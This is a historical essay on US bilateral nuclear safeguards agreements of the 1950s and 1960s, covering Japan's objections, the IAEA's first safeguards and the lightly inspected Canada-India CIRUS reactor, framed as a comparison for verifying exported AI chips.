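# Recipient states' objections to US bilateral nuclear inspectors, and what they suggest about checks on AI chips

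## How US bilateral nuclear safeguards worked

From 1955 the United States supplied nuclear reactors and fuel to friendly governments under two-country treaties called agreements for cooperation. Each recipient state promised to keep them out of any military programme and agreed to let American officials check. *Safeguards* are accounting, reporting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material or equipment from peaceful to military use. They are *bilateral safeguards* when the supplier state applies them itself under its agreement with the recipient. In 1963 the United States began to hand this work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. Some recipients, especially India and Japan, had by then objected to the checks. It is less clear how far their objections caused the change, because the United States had its own reasons for wanting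 it. Proposals to check where exported AI chips are, and how their buyers use them, raise the same choice between using the supplier's inspectors and using inspectors from another body.

### From reactor fuel to weapons material

A reactor runs by splitting uranium-235, an isotope that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction but absorbs some of the reactor's neutrons and turns into plutonium. Either uranium-235 or plutonium will make a bomb. A government needs an isotope separation plant to get nearly pure uranium-235, and in 1958 only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had one. It needs used reactor fuel and a reprocessing plant, which dissolves the fuel and chemically extracts the plutonium, to get plutonium. A reprocessing plant is much cheaper than an isotope separation plant, and a government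 might build one in secret.

In *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports*, the Canadian diplomat Wershof (1958) gave the American delegation in Vienna his government's estimates of the risk that plutonium would be diverted to weapons. Canada's NRX research reactor made about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the planned CANDU power reactor, with a thermal output of 800 megawatts, would make 185 kilograms. If 10 kilograms is enough for one weapon, a government that diverted 5 percent of the output would have enough for a bomb after about twenty years with NRX, but after about one year with CANDU. The Canadians expected that a resident team of inspectors could, at best, limit undetected diversion to roughly 2 percent. At that rate, the power reactor would still yield enough plutonium for a bomb in under three years.

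Most research reactors made far less plutonium than this, but many ran on highly enriched uranium, which a weapon maker can use without enriching it further. An operator could also leave the supplied fuel alone and secretly irradiate undeclared uranium in the reactor to make plutonium. Counting the supplier's fuel would not reveal that, so inspectors had to monitor how the reactor ran as well as what went into it.

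### Conditions on exports after 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States from sharing industrial nuclear know-how with other countries until there were effective safeguards against its destructive use (Willrich, *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, 1966). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 703*, 1954), in Section 123 on cooperation with other nations, allowed exports only to governments that guaranteed to maintain the agreed safeguards, make no military use of the goods, and pass nothing on without American consent.

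The earliest agreements required little more than that, because they provided little. Israel's, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), let it lease up to six kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. Israel had to return used fuel unaltered, which kept it from extracting the plutonium inside. It also had to report each year on the reactor's power levels and fuel consumption and, on request, let American representatives "observe from time to time" the fuel and the reactor. Turkey's agreement had the same six-kilogram ceiling, and in both cases the small quantity was the main safeguard. According to Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*, the fuel came from a pool of 100 kilograms that he had set aside for small research reactors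 and other research abroad.

Power reactors needed far more fuel than research reactors and produced large amounts of plutonium, so from 1956 the United States wrote much wider rights into its agreements. By mid-1959 it had 43 agreements in force, 30 for research and 13 for power, according to a progress report that Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, circulated to its members (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*).

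### What a recipient accepted

Japan's second agreement, signed on 16 June 1958, is a good example of the broader type ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 1958). It allowed Japan to obtain up to 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years. In exchange, Japan accepted obligations that extended from the design stage to the spent fuel.

US bilateral safeguards began with the recipient's pledge of peaceful use. Japan guaranteed that nothing it received would be used for atomic weapons, research on them, or any other military purpose. The United States gave no matching guarantee in the agreement. Japanese negotiators asked what the United States intended by its option to buy surplus plutonium from Japan's reactors. In a memorandum, the State Department cited Eisenhower's 1956 statement that the United States would use such purchases only for peaceful purposes, and said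 this was still US policy.

American officials could also review the design of any reactor they supplied, and of any plant that was to use or process American material, to confirm that it served a civil purpose and could be inspected. Once a plant was running, they could require operating records and reports. These requirements covered the original shipment and any material that Japan produced with American fuel or in an American reactor, including plutonium made in an American reactor from another country's uranium. Officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, called this principle "pursuit". Japan could have American-supplied fuel reprocessed only in facilities that the AEC owned or accepted, and the AEC could decide where to store plutonium for which Japan had no current civil use.

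The inspection clause let the United States designate personnel who "shall have access in Japan to all places and data necessary to account for" the material, and who could make their own measurements. The United States had to consult Japan before naming them, but the text gives Japan no veto. Japanese officials would accompany the inspectors if either government asked. Canada's standard draft, which Wershof attached to his paper, was more explicit, providing for access at all times and to people as well as places.

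If Japan broke these terms and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could suspend or end the agreement and demand the material and equipment back. This was a serious threat to a country building its electricity supply around imported fuel. Japan had no equivalent power over the United States and gained no right to inspect anything there.

The visits were fairly mild. In July 1965, AEC officials described a typical one for the printed record of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's congressional hearings, *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). Before leaving home, the inspectors compared the country's reports with the AEC's shipping records and listed discrepancies and suspiciously large processing losses. The US embassy told the host government about three weeks ahead and suggested an itinerary. After going through the country's central records,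 the inspectors travelled to each reactor, laboratory or fuel plant. They counted fuel elements, compared serial numbers with the shipping documents, and scanned selected elements with a portable gamma-ray spectrometer, which detects the radiation characteristic of uranium-235. In storage pools they looked for the glow that used fuel gives off under water. They could work out a running reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. They took samples home for analysis, and at research sites they went through the experiments in detail to check that none served a military purpose.

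The suppliers knew that none of this could stop a determined government. The AEC officials wrote that safeguards detect diversion and prevent it only indirectly, through fear of the consequences. The Canadians thought that an audit with spot checks would probably miss diversions below 5 to 10 percent, and that no system could keep a government from seizing the plants on its soil. They still recommended audits and spot checks over resident inspectors, because recipients would reject anything onerous as soon as they could buy uranium without controls. Wershof cited India, Sweden and France as countries that had already cut back their programmes or paid for costly domestic production to avoid buying fuel with safeguards attached. So at least one supplier was fitting its checks to what recipients would accept well before the IAEA had inspected anything.

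### A second channel in Vienna

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to contribute fissile material to a common agency, which would shrink their weapon stockpiles and supply reactors around the world. Seventy states signed the Agency's Statute on 26 October 1956, after a conference of 82 states. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, stress that the Agency was meant both to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. The Statute separates *source material* (natural or depleted uranium, and thorium) from *special fissionable material* (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). Delegates later argued at length over this distinction.

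On paper, the Agency's inspectors were at least as intrusive as American ones. AEC officials described the two sets of rights as almost identical in wording. The Agency's Statute is stronger than Japan's 1958 agreement because it gives inspectors access at all times and to any person whose job involves safeguarded material. The Agency's rights could apply when it assisted a project itself, when a state volunteered its own plants, or when supplier and recipient jointly asked it to apply the safeguards in their bilateral agreement. For such a joint request, all three parties sign a *transfer agreement*.

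For several years, though, there were no procedures for exercising these rights. In *Looking back* (1987), a memoir, the long-serving IAEA official Fischer writes that in 1957 the Agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Its governing board first formally debated safeguards in June 1959 and adopted a system only in 1961, for reactors below 100 thermal megawatts. The first IAEA inspection followed in 1962, at the NORA research reactor in Norway. In the meantime, nuclear goods were supplied under American safeguards, another supplier's safeguards, or none. In 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom, the six-country European atomic energy community, would run its own safeguard system, on principles that the U.S. Department of State noted both sides had to agree. Americans carried out the inspections everywhere else that American fuel went, and these were under way by mid-1959.

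Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1965 that bilateral safeguards had always been "an interim measure", adopted so that exports would not have to wait for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The documents support his main point, though he had reason to make the policy look planned in hindsight. Article XI of Japan's 1958 agreement commits both governments to discuss transferring the controls to the Agency whenever either asks, and Seaborg dated the first such clauses to 1956. If the talks failed, either side could end the agreement, but Japan would then have had to return its fuel, so this right gave a recipient little leverage.

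Seaborg's reasons for preferring the Agency were mostly about suppliers. He said that no one country could prevent proliferation alone, and that an international system would be more efficient and more objective. AEC officials added that suppliers who competed by offering looser safeguards would put the whole system at risk. The fear was reasonable because uranium was in surplus by 1959. According to the 1959 report that Lay circulated, a number of states also seemed averse to the Agency's safeguards, so using the Agency was not an obvious way to please recipients.

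### Three kinds of objection

The *sovereignty objection* concerns who inspects, and is the complaint that foreign officials gain rights of entry, inspection or veto inside the recipient's territory. The Canadians wanted a system that would protect recipients' self-esteem as well as their sovereignty. The Soviet Union used the objection as a selling point. Willrich notes that Moscow asked for no explicit safeguards on its own nuclear aid, ostensibly out of respect for the recipient's sovereignty. *Multilateral administration*, in which an international body runs the checks in place of the supplier, meets this objection only if the recipient minds an American inspector more than one from the IAEA. American inspectors at least came from a government that the recipient had chosen to deal with, and some governments minded them less. AEC officials reported a worry that the IAEA might send nationals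 of unfriendly countries, who would harass the plants they visited.

The *discrimination objection* is that controls bind buyers while suppliers and nuclear-armed states stay free of them. Changing the inspector doesn't answer it, because the objection is about who is inspected. The IAEA's Statute was open to this complaint because it tied safeguards to Agency assistance. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the main producers of fissionable material (the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union) would probably never ask for such assistance. India had raised the same point at the 1956 conference on the Statute. *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document to be Considered at Fourth IAEA General Conference* (1960), a State Department instruction to embassies in the National Security Archive, summarised the Soviet bloc's case as a charge that the draft rules would apply only to the atomic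 "have-not" countries, and described India's position as close to that. The charge was aimed at the IAEA's own system, not the American bilaterals. A recipient who held this view had no reason to welcome the transfer of inspections to the IAEA, and would have wanted inspectors in American plants as well. The United States went a short way towards that in 1962, when it voluntarily placed four of its civilian reactors under Agency safeguards, largely to give the Agency's inspectors somewhere to practise.

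Fear for *commercial secrets* can be an objection to who inspects or to who is inspected. A recipient may distrust an inspector whose own country sells rival reactors, or resent that its plants are open to visitors while its competitors' plants are not. Japan got some protection against misuse by inspectors in 1958. In notes exchanged on the day of signing, Japan and the United States agreed that American inspectors would use what they learned solely to establish that the material and plants were in civil use. AEC officials thought the concern was exaggerated, at least where the Agency was the inspector. They argued that its rules protected confidential information and that anyone who sells a reactor abroad must assume that its secrets are out. The argument about sales holds for research reactors bought from American firms, which were most of what inspectors saw before 1965, but it does not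 reassure a country that has begun to develop its own reactors and fuel plants.

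## Japan, 1954–1959: scientists' objections and the first request to the IAEA

Japan came late to nuclear research because the US-led occupation authorities banned it in September 1945, and the ban held until the peace treaty took effect in April 1952. Takekawa (2012), in *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power*, describes the argument that followed in the Science Council of Japan, a government-established organisation of scholars. Some physicists wanted to start a research programme. Others feared, after the Korean War and US pressure on Japan to rearm, that the United States would draw Japanese research into its own weapons work, though they did not oppose peaceful research as such. The Council could not settle the matter for two years.

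On 1 March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll hit a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. The next day, before news of the fallout reached Japan, three conservative parties proposed spending 250 million yen on work towards a reactor. Scientists protested. Tanaka (2009), in *日米原子力研究協定の成立*, a study of Japan's nuclear diplomacy based on Foreign Ministry files, repeats a story that one of the politicians told Seiji Kaya, president of the Science Council of Japan, that the scholars had been dozing and he was slapping their cheeks with a wad of banknotes.

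The boat reached port on 14 March with a sick crew, and a newspaper broke the story two days later. The US government at first would not admit that the test had exposed the men to fallout. Relations between the two countries fell to what some called their worst point since the war. A petition against the hydrogen bomb had 14 million signatures by the autumn, when one of the crew died, and more than 30 million by August 1955. Yet the three largest national newspapers went on supporting nuclear power, as Takekawa shows. Many Japanese wanted reactors, but it was harder to accept them from the country that had bombed Hiroshima, banned nuclear research in Japan, and just irradiated a fishing crew.

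### The Science Council's principles

The Science Council adopted its conditions for atomic research on 23 April 1954. They became known as the three principles, usually given as openness, democracy and independence.

Openness meant that the Japanese public should have full information about atomic research and its uses. This principle was the most likely to conflict with an American agreement, because a clause protecting classified data would have violated it. Democratic management meant that Japan should not copy other countries' research systems without thought, and should respect the freedom of all competent researchers. This was mainly a demand on the Japanese government, although security vetting imported from abroad would also have violated it. Independence meant that research should proceed by "the free will of the Japanese people", which would be hard to reconcile with a supplier's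 power to forbid an experiment or recall the fuel. According to Tanaka, a committee draft in March had listed peace instead of independence. The final text dealt with peace separately, in a refusal to do any research connected with atomic weapons, Japanese or foreign.

The principles did not rule out inspection. In its statement, the Council recalled its earlier call for effective international control of atomic energy, which would have required some kind of inspector. On 19 December 1955 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed an Atomic Energy Basic Law that followed the principles, so critics of later agreements could appeal to Japanese law as well as to the scientists' wishes.

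### Bargaining over the research agreement, 1955

The American offer arrived on 11 January 1955, a week after the two governments had settled compensation for the Lucky Dragon. It proposed eight projects, including help in building a research reactor. The Foreign Ministry kept the offer secret until the *Asahi* newspaper reported it in April, but by then officials had consulted the interested bodies. Kaya thought it was too soon. The Economic Deliberation Agency, a planning ministry, considered the offer essential because Japan had so little uranium.

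Tanaka's files show that officials hesitated that April because the international agency Eisenhower had proposed might soon supply nuclear material, in which case Japan might not need an agreement with the United States. When the Japanese embassy in Washington tried to find out whether this was likely, the State Department declined to show it the draft Statute, said that the agency would take a long time to start work, and repeated that it wanted bilateral agreements in any case. Some officials also thought it wise to wait for the United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva that August, where they expected both superpowers to release information. The Americans wanted signatures before the conference, partly so that they could advertise their generosity there.

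The scientists worried more about secrecy. They feared that military secrets would come with the fuel and that Japanese laboratories would be drawn into secret weapons research. On 15 April the Science Council asked the government to be careful, because an agreement might contain a secrecy clause that broke the three principles. American officials replied informally that they would probably ask for safe keeping of the leased material but not for secrecy. On 6 May the Foreign Ministry obtained the text of the American agreement with Turkey. Japanese officials took it to be the model for their own, and the ministry concluded from it that Japan would receive no classified information. The physicist Shin'ichirō Tomonaga still argued that Japan should put its domestic arrangements in order first, and said that a year's delay would do no harm. Industry wanted to go ahead, and the main business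 federation, Keidanren, attacked the three principles as an obstacle to development. The cabinet approved negotiations on 20 May.

Japan then asked for several changes to the American draft:

- It wanted to drop Article 9, in which both countries expressed the hope of cooperating later on power reactors.
- It wanted a term of five years instead of ten, partly because nobody knew when the IAEA would be working.
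- It wanted "peaceful uses" in the title instead of "civil uses".
- It wanted the Japanese text to be authentic alongside the English, and asked for many small changes of wording.

The American negotiators first said they could not give Japan special treatment, but then gave way on most points. They accepted the five-year term and moved Article 9 into a separate exchange of notes, though they kept the phrase "civil uses". Tanaka suspects that the Japanese side knew how much Washington wanted the signature of the one country it had attacked with atomic bombs. The United States also had a reason to keep power stations out of the deal. Congressman Sidney Yates had proposed building one in Hiroshima, and according to *Atoms for Peace in Japan* (2009), American officials felt such a gift might look like an admission of guilt.

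When the two sides initialled the text in June, opponents complained that the notes still tied Japan's future development to the United States. They also disliked the repeated phrase about acting by mutual agreement, which they thought would make Japanese research depend on foreign permission. The governments signed the agreement on 14 November 1955, and it entered into force on 27 December.

All of these complaints were about dependence. Scientists feared that the United States would draw them into military work, and industrialists, though enthusiastic, feared that American capital would take the market before they could enter it. Israel's agreement, from the same series, let American representatives observe the fuel and the reactor from time to time, but none of the main Japanese demands that Tanaka lists concerned such visits. He was not looking for complaints about inspectors, so their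 absence from his list doesn't prove that nobody made any. Still, he worked from the Japanese negotiating record, where a serious complaint should have appeared.

### What the fuel lease required

Japan leased its first reactor fuel from the AEC under an agreement signed on 23 November 1956. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material Between the Government of Japan* (1956) shows how much control a supplier could keep without posting anyone abroad. The lease covered about 10 kilograms of uranium, enriched to between 19.5 and 20 percent and containing 2 kilograms of uranium-235. The fuel was for a small research reactor that North American Aviation had built for the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute at Tokai.

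Japan never owned this fuel. It paid a yearly charge of 4 percent of the uranium's value, plus the value of any uranium the reactor consumed. It had to ship the fuel back to the United States at its own expense by 30 September 1960, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Japan also bore any loss, whatever the cause, and indemnified the American government against claims arising from the fuel after delivery. The chemical recovery of the used uranium had to take place in the United States.

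The Japanese ambassador, Masayuki Tani, won some protection in letters exchanged the same day. Japan would get no credit for the plutonium in the used fuel, since there would be very little, but this would not set a precedent for later leases. The letters also confirmed that the lease did not place Japan under the jurisdiction of American courts without its consent. Where the bill depended on a measurement, the two governments would choose the analyst together and split the cost. None of the lease's six articles mentions inspectors, although the lease was subject to the guarantees in the 1955 agreement. The AEC had no great need of inspectors because the lease covered so little uranium, all of it due back within four years.

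### The physicists' call to wait

By the time of the lease, the two governments were already discussing a larger agreement for power reactors. These talks prompted the clearest Japanese appeal to wait for the IAEA, which came from the Elementary Particle Theory Group (1956), an association of researchers in particle and nuclear theory. The group argued that Japan should put off any power agreement with "a specific country" at least until the Agency had started work. It adopted the appeal in Kyoto on 30 October 1956, four days after the IAEA Statute was signed, and circulated it in English with a covering letter dated 30 November and a copy of the Science Council's 1954 statement.

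The physicists gave two reasons, both based on a draft then in circulation. The draft barred a recipient from altering used fuel before delivering it to the AEC for reprocessing. Researchers need to cut open a fuel element to study what happened inside it, and the physicists wrote that free research was impossible on such terms.

Their other reason concerned the IAEA. The draft already provided for the two governments to consult about letting the Agency administer the safeguards. If they could not agree, either could end the agreement, and Japan would then have to return all its nuclear material. The physicists saw that this threatened only Japan. Japan was about to join the Agency's Board of Governors as a representative of countries with little atomic development, and they expected the Agency to put its members on a more equal footing. They thought a Japanese governor would be unable in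 practice to oppose the AEC's view if Japan stood to lose its fuel.

This argument favors the IAEA but has little to do with who carries out inspections. Neither the letter nor the statement contains a complaint about American officials entering Japanese plants. The physicists objected to the AEC's control over the fuel and the effect that control would have on Japan's vote in Vienna. Transferring inspections to the IAEA would not have met either objection if Japan had still held the fuel under an American contract with a recall clause.

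### The power agreements of 1958

The government did not follow the advice, or followed only its literal wording. The IAEA was established in July 1957, and Japan signed its power agreement with the United States on 16 June 1958, before the Agency had supplied anything to anyone. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *原子力の非軍事的利用に関する協力のための日本国政府とアメリカ合衆国政府との間の協定*, a bilingual text of the agreement, opens with Japan's wish to design, build and run power reactors. In 1955, Japanese negotiators had insisted on removing even a statement of hope for such cooperation from the main text of that year's agreement.

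The clauses that had troubled the physicists changed little. The AEC kept control over reprocessing, and under Article XI, failed talks on IAEA administration could still lead to the return of the fuel. The two governments eventually used Article XI in the transfer agreement of 23 September 1963.

Japan signed a second power agreement, with Britain, in London on the same day. *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1959) records that it entered into force on 5 December 1958. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority also agreed to train Japanese students, in its own schools where possible. Having a second supplier made Japan less dependent on any one government, though it still had to accept foreign conditions. Japan's first commercial power reactor was British.

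In October 1957 the American embassy in London reported that Japan seemed to want the safeguards in its planned agreement with Britain transferred early to the IAEA. If the embassy was right, the Japanese government preferred the Agency to a supplier as inspector well before it had experience of either. This is rare evidence of Japan's view on who should inspect, but it is an American diplomat's account of Japan's position in talks with Britain, and it gives no reason for the preference.

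Japanese critics also wanted a commitment from the United States, which a change of inspector could not have given them. The State Department's policy statement on surplus plutonium did not satisfy them because they wanted an explicit guarantee. American officials prepared an amendment that would limit any plutonium the United States bought from Japan to peaceful purposes. This was very probably the protocol that the two governments signed on 9 October 1958, a date given in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *新日米原子力協力協定*. The complaint was an early, narrow form of the discrimination objection, which Japan raised again on a much larger scale over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

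The Japanese were arguing about the terms of treaties in these years, and objections to the inspectors themselves are hard to find. The closest is the June 1958 exchange of notes on commercial secrets, which accepted the visits but limited the risk to those secrets. Objections may be scarce partly because hardly anyone had yet had to open a laboratory to an inspector. The 1955 agreement covered only a few kilograms of fuel, and American inspections abroad were only just starting by mid-1959.

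### Uranium from Vienna

While Japan was signing agreements with the United States and Britain, it was also planning a reactor of its own design. A government council had decided in June 1954 that Japan should build a small experimental reactor itself, and a mission sent abroad that winter recommended one that used natural uranium and heavy water. This suited Japan, which was worried about dependence, because many more governments could sell natural uranium than enriched uranium. The plan led to the Japan Research Reactor-3 (JRR-3), which had a thermal output of 10 megawatts.

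In 1958 Japan asked the IAEA for three tonnes of natural uranium, about half of what the reactor needed. It was the first such request, and the Agency's Board began to discuss it in October. Most governors were glad to have a customer. They also had to decide what checks should accompany the uranium, and governments that accepted IAEA safeguards argued with those that opposed them. The argument continued into the spring of 1959, and a general debate on safeguards began that June.

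IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1959) contains two agreements signed on 24 March 1959. Under the first, Canada donated between 3,000 and 3,200 kilograms of uranium metal to the Agency. Under the second, the Agency sold the uranium to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram, a little over $100,000 in total. Japan promised not to use the uranium, or any plutonium made from it, for any military purpose. It also needed the Agency's written consent to use the uranium in any other project or to send it abroad.

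The letter, from Director General Sterling Cole, set out the first safeguards the IAEA ever applied. They were provisional, because the Agency had no general rules yet, and covered only the period until the reactor started up. Before delivery, Japan had to provide drawings of the instruments that measured the reactor's power and explain how it would work out the plutonium content of each used fuel element. Twice a year it had to report the weight, form and location of the uranium. Every fuel element needed a serial number and a recorded uranium weight accurate to half a kilogram. Japan also had to report immediately any incident that caused the loss of more than 150 kilograms of uranium, about 5 percent of the shipment.

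Agency representatives could take samples, test instruments and examine the accounts. They had access at all times to places, data and anyone whose job involved the uranium. Japanese officials could accompany them but not delay them. In a dispute, the Board's decisions could bind Japan immediately, even during arbitration. Japan also agreed to follow any detailed requirements the Agency later set within its Statute.

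Japan volunteered for Agency safeguards, so it probably did not resent foreign inspectors on principle. It may have minded inspectors from a supplier more than inspectors from the Agency. That reading fits the London telegram and the physicists' hopes for the Agency, since Japan had a seat on the Board that would write the rules and none on the AEC. But Japan had other reasons to go to the Agency. It needed uranium, and as a Board member it had an interest in giving the Agency something to do. Japan also had to accept little in return, since the safeguards covered three tonnes of natural uranium in a single research reactor, and Cole wrote that the Agency did not intend to send anyone until shortly before start-up.

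In 1961 the IAEA adopted its general rules, which exempted small stocks of natural uranium, and Japan's stock was below the limit. *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (IAEA, 1962) reproduces the letter of March 1962 in which Cole's successor, Sigvard Eklund, cancelled the safeguards against diversion at JRR-3 with immediate effect. The reactor first ran later that year. The IAEA's first safeguards had therefore lapsed before the first visit Cole had planned, and the Agency carried out its first inspection in Norway instead.

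## India and Canada, 1956–1960: self-inspection at the CIRUS reactor

Canada gave the uranium for Japan's JRR-3 and let the IAEA attach safeguards to it. Canada was also building a larger research reactor for India at Trombay, near Bombay. Both reactors used natural uranium and heavy water, but India accepted far fewer checks than Japan did. Officials first called the Indian reactor the Canada-India Reactor, and later CIRUS, because the United States supplied the heavy water. Canada and the United States relied on India's promise of peaceful use rather than on inspectors. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from CIRUS.

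### A reactor as foreign aid

Lester Pearson, Canada's external affairs minister, formally offered the reactor in October 1955, at a Singapore meeting of the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for South and South-East Asia. According to Papers Past's *Asian Atom Institute*, a press report from the meeting, he offered it for use by the plan's Asian members generally. At the same session, the American delegation promised a reactor for a proposed regional institute.

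India and Canada signed their agreement on 28 April 1956. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the text, Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and of supervising its installation, and it trained Indian staff. India provided the site, the facilities, and local labour and materials. The project cost about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as aid, according to the Canadian campaign group CCNR (1996). India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The fuel could come from either country, under arrangements the two governments would agree on before the reactor was ready to run.

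CIRUS had the same design as NRX, the Canadian research reactor that Wershof used in 1958 as his example of a modest risk. The risk was modest only if a government had to divert the plutonium a little at a time. By his figures, a government free to use all of it would have enough for a bomb in little more than a year.

Canada had several reasons not to press India. Bratt (1998), in *CANDU or CANDON'T*, argues that Canada badly wanted a first foreign customer to prove that it was more than a junior partner to the United States and Britain. It also hoped for repeat orders, wanted to keep the Soviet Union out, and trusted India as a fellow member of the Commonwealth. Khazaeli (2018), in *Atomic Middle Power*, puts more weight on national identity, arguing that the deal let Canada show off its nuclear skill and set itself apart from its two larger allies. A Canadian official quoted by Bratt admitted,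 "We knew that reactor was naked", but recalled that the commercial side kept warning that India would buy elsewhere. The warning was plausible because France had negotiated a reactor agreement with India in 1951, the first between any two countries, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*.

The American share of the project was just as loosely controlled. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to slow neutrons and sustain a chain reaction. According to Anderson's *Slow Release*, Canada had already committed most of its own supply, so it turned to the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission judged the sale to be in the interest of national security and added 11 short tons to the 10 it had already approved, at $28 a pound, or about $616,000 for the 11 tons. Its 1956 minutes list two conditions: India had to use the heavy water in its research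 reactor programme and keep it within Indian jurisdiction. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the contract also limited the heavy water to peaceful purposes. The minutes mention no inspections, although the commission began writing broad inspection rights into its power agreements that same year.

### The letter to Nehru

By early 1960 the reactor was almost ready, and the two governments had to settle the question of fuel. On 6 February the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi set out the terms in a letter to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. Both governments wanted to keep the arrangement quiet. Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy in Washington showed the letter to an American official but did not let him keep a copy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), dated 26 April, contains that official's summary of its six numbered paragraphs:

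1. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements for the reactor.
2. Indian-made fuel elements would receive special consideration.
3. India and Canada would use the Canadian material, and any plutonium made with it, only for peaceful purposes.
4. The Indian Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and inspect itself, and would make a physical audit of the fuel elements once a year.
5. If Canada asked, India would agree to a joint audit, and the two sides would write the report together.
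6. The audit would cover only the plutonium that came from Canadian fuel elements.

This paraphrase comes from a reader who disliked the terms, but Williamson did not dispute it when he came back three days later to defend the arrangement.

The fourth paragraph put the organisation that ran the reactor in charge of checking it. In Japan, by contrast, the IAEA had reserved the right to test the instruments at JRR-3 and to examine the accounts at any time. Canada had the right to ask for a joint audit, so India was willing to let foreigners help count its fuel, and Canadian advisers were already working at the reactor. But Canada could not send inspectors on its own authority, and if it called for an audit, India would help write the findings.

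The last paragraph was unworkable, as the letter acknowledged. CIRUS would burn Canadian and Indian fuel elements side by side. Plutonium builds up inside each element, so an auditor could in principle use the elements' serial numbers and time in the core to estimate how much came from the Canadian ones. But the operator kept those records. Once a reprocessing plant dissolved the elements together, nothing in the plutonium would show which country's uranium it came from, so India could claim that any plutonium it wanted to use had come from its own fuel.

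The two governments responded by dealing in equivalent amounts of plutonium. India could offer Canada, at a fair market price, as much plutonium as the 100 Canadian elements had produced. Canada had the first option to buy, for peaceful uses only, any that India did not want to keep. Since India could keep all of it, the arrangement gave Canada no control over the plutonium.

Even accurate accounts of the Canadian fuel elements would have missed much of the plutonium. The chain reaction runs through the whole core, so neutrons from Canadian fuel also make plutonium in the Indian elements next to it. The American principle of "pursuit" would have covered that plutonium. India's 1956 promise of peaceful use covered the whole reactor, but the audit in the 1960 letter left out any plutonium from Indian uranium, so it would cover less as India made more of its own fuel.

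### "No safeguards"

The Americans had first heard of the arrangement from Homi Bhabha, the physicist who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission. He told them that India and Canada had found a formula that let the Canadians verify their fuel rods, and suggested that similar wording might suit the United States. After reading the letter, the State Department official told Williamson that he thought it meant Canada had no safeguards at all, and that the United States would not accept such wording.

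His main worry was the effect on other countries. Canada was arguing for strong safeguards at the IAEA, and would look foolish if its terms with India became known. Other suppliers would then soften their own terms for natural-uranium reactors. The United States mostly sold reactors that used enriched uranium, but its manufacturers would press it to match the looser conditions, and he doubted that it could resist. He did not mention the American heavy water in the same reactor.

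Speaking off the record, Williamson agreed with much of this. He said Lorne Gray, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that developed Canada's reactors, had negotiated the original deal with Bhabha. Canada's foreign ministry learned of it only afterwards and insisted on an exchange between governments. Bhabha had wanted to keep the deal even from his own government. When the American asked whether Wershof, who had led Canada's fight for IAEA safeguards, knew about the deal, Williamson could not say. A company that wanted its reactor to succeed was therefore first responsible for the terms, and diplomats had to work from what it had already conceded. Williamson thought the only possible explanation was that Canada had made a mistake, recognised it, and would not repeat it.

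When he returned on 29 April, he offered a fuller defence. He said Canada had negotiated the original agreement in 1956, before anyone was stressing safeguards, and could not add them to a supplementary agreement when the main one had none. The American replied that his own government used later amendments and fuel contracts to add whatever it had first left out. Canada could have tried the same, since the 1956 agreement had expressly left the fuel terms open. His claim that nobody was stressing safeguards was also not quite true, since American agreements already provided for reports and visits in 1955, even for reactors that used a few kilograms of fuel.

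Williamson's better argument was that if Canada had refused, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians expected such a core to fail and damage their reputation, so they made concessions to keep their advisers on the site and their fuel in the reactor, at least for the start-up. Bhabha and his colleague Brahm Prakash had made sure that Indian engineers learned to produce fuel rods of the required quality, so that Canada would have no claim to the plutonium, according to a biography of Bhabha (Dadabhoy 2023). But a failed start-up would have hurt India too, so Canada may have had more bargaining power than it used.

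CIRUS is one of the clearest cases of a supplier giving way to a recipient over inspections, so Bhabha's reasons for wanting weak terms matter. India was already arguing in public that safeguards discriminated against countries like itself, but it also had practical reasons to avoid restrictions on its plutonium. Dadabhoy notes that in 1958 Nehru approved Project Phoenix, a plan to extract plutonium from CIRUS fuel. Bhabha hoped to use plutonium as fuel in breeder reactors, which make more of it than they burn, so Dadabhoy goes too far in concluding that the urgency can only have come from an interest in weapons. The interest in weapons was real, though. In 1960 Nehru asked Bhabha, in front of a visiting American executive, whether he could build a bomb. Bhabha said it would take about a year, which was far too optimistic, and Nehru replied, "Well, don't do it until I tell you to." A government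 that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb had reason to resist any inspector with real powers, whether Canadian, American or from the IAEA.

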